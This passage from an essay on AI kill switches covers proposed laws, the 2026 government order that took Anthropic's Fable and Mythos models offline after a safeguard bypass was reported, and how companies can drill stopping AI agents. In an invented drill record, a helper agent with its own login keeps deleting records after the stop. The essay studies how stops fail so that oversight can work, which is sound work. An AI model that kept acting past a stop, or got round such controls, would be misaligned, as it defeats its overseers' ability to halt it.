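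Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean among the recent proposals to require kill switches. Neither was law when they wrote on 12 November. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, so requiring private companies to build a switch would normally take legislation. Drafters in Washington or Sacramento could improve on Lieu's bill by naming a deputy for each official and requiring each company to answer its emergency line at any hour.

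Congress might limit what California can do. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but had not yet published the text.

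### Two models withdrawn on a Friday

Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed the order and said the company was disabling the models for everyone. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

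The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the time of the letter comes from Anthropic.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the telephone call |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials telephone and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company | – |
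| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 4 h 21 min |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | About 9 h |

Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to stop the models after the formal order, although the letter arrived in the middle of a working afternoon in California. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the company had a strong reason to act quickly. A response that fast would have cut short the four-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been far too slow for the database agent's 30-minute harm window. It is unclear from this episode how long a stop would take if the letter arrived while the company's leaders were asleep.

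Commerce improvised the legal basis for the ban, using an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology.

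A further difficulty is that Fable's users receive its answers, not the model itself. Under the rules, an export inside the United States requires "releasing" technology to a foreigner, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) doubts that providing answers counts. Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June.

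Few people outside the government knew who could lift the restriction. On 18 June, four members of the House, including Lieu, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what criteria would end it and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later, a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that review made a fast order possible, but it also meant that one department could disable a product worldwide without another agency's agreement.

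On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Until then, the order had kept some Anthropic staff from accessing the models they were supposed to repair. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after an absence of about two and a half weeks.

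Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to end the suspension. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models, and it is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for reporting such weaknesses. The team would help with the problem of absent overseers, because next time a report might reach someone at Anthropic before it reached the White House.

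### Whether governments should hold a switch

The best argument for government power is that operators don't bear all the harm their agents do. A company that loses money by stopping has a reason to wait, and Hugging Face had no way to make OpenAI stop. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, adds that someone who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator with legal authority and a current contact list could shorten that delay, and could order several companies to stop at once. Even Anthropic, while complying under protest, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

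Governments can also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested the technique in the Amazon report, it found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom it shared the report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. If they were right, the order barely limited what attackers could do. It did disrupt defenders' work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity industry. An administration official defended singling out Anthropic, telling Axios that no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos.

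The power to stop an AI system can also be used to punish a company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. There is no proof of that, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the government acts by private letter and doesn't disclose its reasons. The official who defended the lack of review also told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow its voluntary process for releasing models.

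The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch would cause a catastrophe. That is overstated when an official sends an order and the company carries it out, because an attacker would have to deceive both. The risk is more serious if a government can shut systems down directly, as it could with chip licences, because someone might steal that access.

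A national order also has effects abroad, and the government may not want all of them. The American order cut off British and Japanese customers whose governments had no say in it. In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the decision with the reason that Britain would still be at the mercy of systems "created in the US". This is a fair objection to relying on a British switch for protection against American superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to a switch for agents that run in Britain, such as one that sends out a London hospital's test results, because British officials could reach them.

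Much of the danger of error and abuse comes from orders with no end date. Suppose that suspending a popular model costs its users $20 million a day but would prevent a $5 billion loss if the danger is real. By the earlier formula, an 18-day suspension costing $360 million is justified only if the chance of danger is above about 6.7%. For a one-day suspension the threshold is 0.4%, provided the company can repair the fault in that time. An official with weak evidence could therefore justify a one-day order much more easily.

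A law could let any one of several duty officers suspend a system for 24 hours, and require a more senior official to give written reasons for each extension. If that official did not respond, the government's order would lapse, but the system would stay off until the person at the company with authority to restart it let it run again.

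## Testing the chain before it is needed

When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the company took more than four and a half hours to comply. A company that has never tried to stop its own AI agents can only guess how long stopping them would take.

### How ready organisations think they are

ISACA, a professional association for people in IT auditing, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 such professionals about AI at their organisations (ISACA, 2026). Fifty-six percent didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. One in five didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm.

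Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*. Another 39% didn't know whether such a process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Excluding them raises the 12% to about 20%. ISACA also found that 21% of 681 European respondents thought they could halt a system within half an hour, which is the harm window in the overnight database job.

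These figures measure what people know, not what their companies can do. An auditor may not know how to halt an agent that an engineer at the same company could halt in a minute. The 32% may also be wrong, since they reported a belief rather than a measured time. The 2024 edition of the poll, described in ISACA's *The AI Reality*, ran online with a stated margin of error of two percentage points. That margin covers chance variation in a random sample, but not the possibility that people who choose to answer differ from those who don't. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits if readers are worried. And it polled people before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have prompted some companies to write a plan.

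### A drill at two in the morning

Before the 2024 Olympics, a hospital department near Paris tested how quickly it could recall its 44 doctors in an emergency. More than 80% answered in the daytime, according to Lamamri, David and colleagues (2025), in *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games*, but only 3% answered at night, because their phones were on silent. Daytime tests alone would have misled the hospital about its response at night. The alert went to a messaging group for the whole department, so an engineer on call should be far easier to reach.

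The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power and Emergency Preparedness* criticises the big exercises at American nuclear plants on similar grounds. Staff know the date months ahead, and the simulated accident begins at about nine on a working morning. Plants also hold smaller drills without notice outside office hours. The US nuclear regulator's inspection procedure, *Emergency Response Organization Staffing and Augmentation System* (2026), lets inspectors either review the response times from these drills or just check that enough staff live within the required travel time. The second check doesn't show whether staff would wake up when called.

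For the database job, the company could use a copy of the agent that tidies invented customer records but has the same monitoring, paging and stop controls as the real one. A full drill would go like this:

1. A controller who isn't on the rota picks a night, writes down how to call the drill off, and arranges for someone else to handle real alerts. Only the first responder knows about the drill, and the controller has told them not to answer.
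2. At 2:00 a.m. the controller makes the copy delete records too fast. Nobody sends the page by hand, because that would skip the test of whether the software notices.
3. The first responder ignores the page, which should pass to the second after the usual time-out.
4. The second responder has to stop the agent, not explain how they would. The controller doesn't help.
5. The controller checks that the stop worked by trying the agent's old credentials and looking for helper agents and scheduled jobs.
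6. Someone without restart authority tries to restart the agent, and the system should refuse. In the morning the operations manager, who holds that authority in the company's authority table, establishes the cause, records a decision and restarts it.

The copy's default stop has to be off for this drill, or it would halt the agent before the second responder was fully awake. The company can test the default stop on another night by telling everyone not to answer.

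A harder version of the test begins with a stop command that doesn't work. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) recommends this version to companies that run broadband networks. The responder presses STOP and the screen confirms it, but the deletions continue. This tests whether people check the result or rely on the confirmation.

A company should start with low-risk tests. Google's first disaster exercises were safe and sometimes not very useful, but they got teams to take part. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of the programme, acknowledges that later exercises caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Google therefore requires a plan for reversing each test and keeps a command centre of experts who can step in.

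Copies have a weakness too, since they may be set up differently from the real system. Meta's *Lights out systems on* (2026) describes how the company started with new and duplicate groups of data centres, moved on to small live ones, and finally cut the power to large live ones without preparing them first. The company with the database agent can test its real system with less disruption. Once drills on the copy go well, it can stop the real agent and lose only one night's tidying.

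Some responders may start to suspect that every page is a drill. This does little harm if the instructions are the same either way, because responders stop the agent first and find out later whether the page was a drill. The company should still let anyone it wakes start work late the next day.

### What to record

The times in this record of a drill are invented.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the deletions began |
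|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The copy starts deleting records too fast | 0 |
| 2:04 | The software detects it | 4 |
| 2:05 | The first responder gets a page and, as instructed, ignores it | 5 |
| 2:10 | The page passes to the second responder | 10 |
| 2:13 | The second responder acknowledges it | 13 |
| 2:17 | They decide to stop the agent but find that their login has expired | 17 |
| 2:25 | They reach the third responder, who revokes the agent's credentials | 25 |
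| 2:32 | A helper agent with its own login finishes its last batch of deletions | 32 |

The deletions continued for two minutes past the company's 30-minute harm window. If the company timed only the stop, it would think it had beaten the window by five minutes.

The NRC normally expects nuclear plants to measure response time from when the plant declares an emergency until each responder is ready to take up their duties. That leaves out detection, the step that failed at Hugging Face. For an AI agent, response time should be measured from the first harmful action to the last.

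The record should also state who took each step and under what authority, what kept running after the stop, what broke, and how long the restart took. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to keep searchable logs of an agent's reasoning steps, tool use and observations. A drill is a good time to check that those logs survive when someone terminates the agent.

Each fault then needs a person to fix it and a date for a retest. The NRC's inspectors look for repeat failures, and the company should too, because a login that expired before one drill and still doesn't work in the next shows that nobody fixed it.

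### What thirty successful drills prove

Suppose the company runs 30 full drills and every one succeeds. If the chain really fails with probability p, and the drills are independent, then:

chance of 30 successes in a row = (1 − p)³⁰

With a failure rate of 10%, that chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A chain that fails one time in ten could therefore still produce a perfect record, though it would need some luck. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would give such a record less than 5% of the time. For 30 drills, this leaves every rate up to about 9.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

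highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of drills without a failure

If all 30 drills succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need 300 drills without a failure. A single failure among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

Few companies will ever run 30 drills. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a full drill twice a year and a discussion of the steps every quarter. At that rate, 30 drills take 15 years. By then the staff, the agents and the paging software will all have changed, so the early results will mean little.

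The company can test some parts of the chain far more often. Software could start and stop a test agent every hour, which gives 3,000 stops in about four months. If none fails, the failure rate of that step is probably below 0.1%. The company can't test human steps, such as waking an engineer, that often, so the evidence for them will always be the weakest. This is a good reason to keep leases and default stops even after a long run of successful drills.

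Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving there are none. One failed drill can reveal an expired login that 30 successful drills missed.

### What drills tend to find

In its annual exercise, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), Google breaks live systems and bars key experts and managers from helping. One exercise simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google and Meta describe their own programmes, and neither compares itself with a company that doesn't run drills, so their accounts can't show how many outages the drills prevented, though they are better evidence of what goes wrong.

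Drills can reveal that people cannot reach emergency instructions. When Google tested its written plan for emergency communications in its first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it and tried to join, but the line held only 40. In the earthquake exercise, offices elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but the simulated earthquake had disabled the system needed to redirect pages to them.

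Emergency instructions for an AI agent can depend on the same system they tell responders to shut down. AWS considers this the most common and most dangerous fault in such instructions, though it gives no figures. For example, if a company keeps its stop instructions in an online handbook on the same server as its database agent, an engineer who disconnects the server can no longer read the next step. Responders should have a copy on paper or saved on their phones.

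On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) said that engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely, even by the backup route, and that many of their tools for investigating outages had failed too. They had to go to the buildings, where security designed to keep out intruders slowed them down. The outage lasted more than six hours, according to Meta (2023), as the company is now called.

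A drill can help even when the real emergency differs from the one rehearsed. Facebook had long practised losing an entire region, but never the network that connected its regions. When that network failed, the practice still helped Facebook recover, because engineers had learned to switch everything back on gradually. Doing so all at once could have caused new crashes.

When Meta prepared to cut the power to whole regions, it found that its shutdown signal also shut down the software managing the shutdown. Some services never received the signal, and nothing was left to stop them. Meta fixed this by letting the managing software ignore such signals. A company with a command to stop all its agents should check that the command doesn't also stop the program that sends it.

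A plan to cut the electricity as a last resort also needs testing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. It also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

Drills can reveal steps that depend on one person or one place. Google moved a system for tracking approvals to another site, but everyone who could give the critical approvals was in Mountain View and out of reach. They were also the only people who could name replacements. The company with the database agent should therefore treat its operations manager as unavailable in one of its drills. The chief executive would then have to transfer restart authority in writing, perhaps for the first time.

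People who can't find the official procedure will improvise. During an exercise, one Google data centre needed diesel for its generators, and its staff didn't know where to find the process for emergency spending. A colleague offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. An engineer who can't find the instructions for stopping an AI system may also improvise, and wipe the server.

Emergency accounts expire easily because people hardly ever use them. If the company disables any account that has been idle for 90 days, it may disable the emergency ones first. Responders can prevent this by using their emergency accounts once a month to stop a test agent.

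Telephone numbers also go out of date. *When disaster strikes*, a study of 64 emergency primary-care centres in Norway, found that 61% regularly updated their lists of staff to call. Only 17% had a recall plan that allowed for the loss of the internet or mobile phones.

A fallback plan can depend on work that people can no longer do by hand. The hospital's plan assumes that laboratory staff can telephone urgent results whenever the agent stops. If 60 urgent results arrive every hour and each call takes four minutes, the work requires four people. If only two are on duty at night, they can make 30 calls an hour, and after four hours 120 results are waiting. The plan worked when the hospital had fewer tests or more staff, but nobody noticed when it stopped working.

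The hospital can safely rehearse a stop by having staff telephone the results for an hour while the agent keeps sending them. No patient depends on the calls, and the hospital learns how many people it needs and whether newer staff know whom to ring. Staff won't feel the pressure of a real stop, but they will have done the work at least once.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that bills now before the US Congress could lead AI companies to cut off their customers, who need a plan for a stop they didn't order. One hour of practice may not be enough, because a laboratory that can manage without its agent for one night may not manage for as long as Claude Fable 5 was unavailable in June.

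### A checklist for an outside reviewer

The NRC budgets four to five hours every two years for checking a plant's emergency staffing and call-out system. It budgets 80 to 85 hours for evaluating a full exercise, and NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) tells inspectors to judge whether the plant can find and correct its own weaknesses. Someone reviewing one company's arrangements for stopping an AI agent could get through this list in about a day:

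1. Ask three people on the rota, separately, who may stop the agent and who may restart it. Compare their answers with the authority table.
2. Pick a recent night, a weekend and a public holiday. Find out who was on call, and check that their logins and telephone numbers work today.
3. Read the record of the last unannounced night drill. Compare the time from the first harmful action to the last with the harm window.
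4. Watch someone other than the agent's builder stop it, then watch someone without restart authority fail to restart it.
5. Ask to see the stop instructions on a device with no connection to the company's network.
6. Ask when the default stop and the backup paging route last worked in a test.
7. Find out when staff last did the agent's work by hand, for how long, and how far behind they fell.
8. List the faults from the last three drills and look for any that appear twice.
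9. At three in the morning, ring the number that outsiders are supposed to use, and see whether the person who answers can stop the agent.
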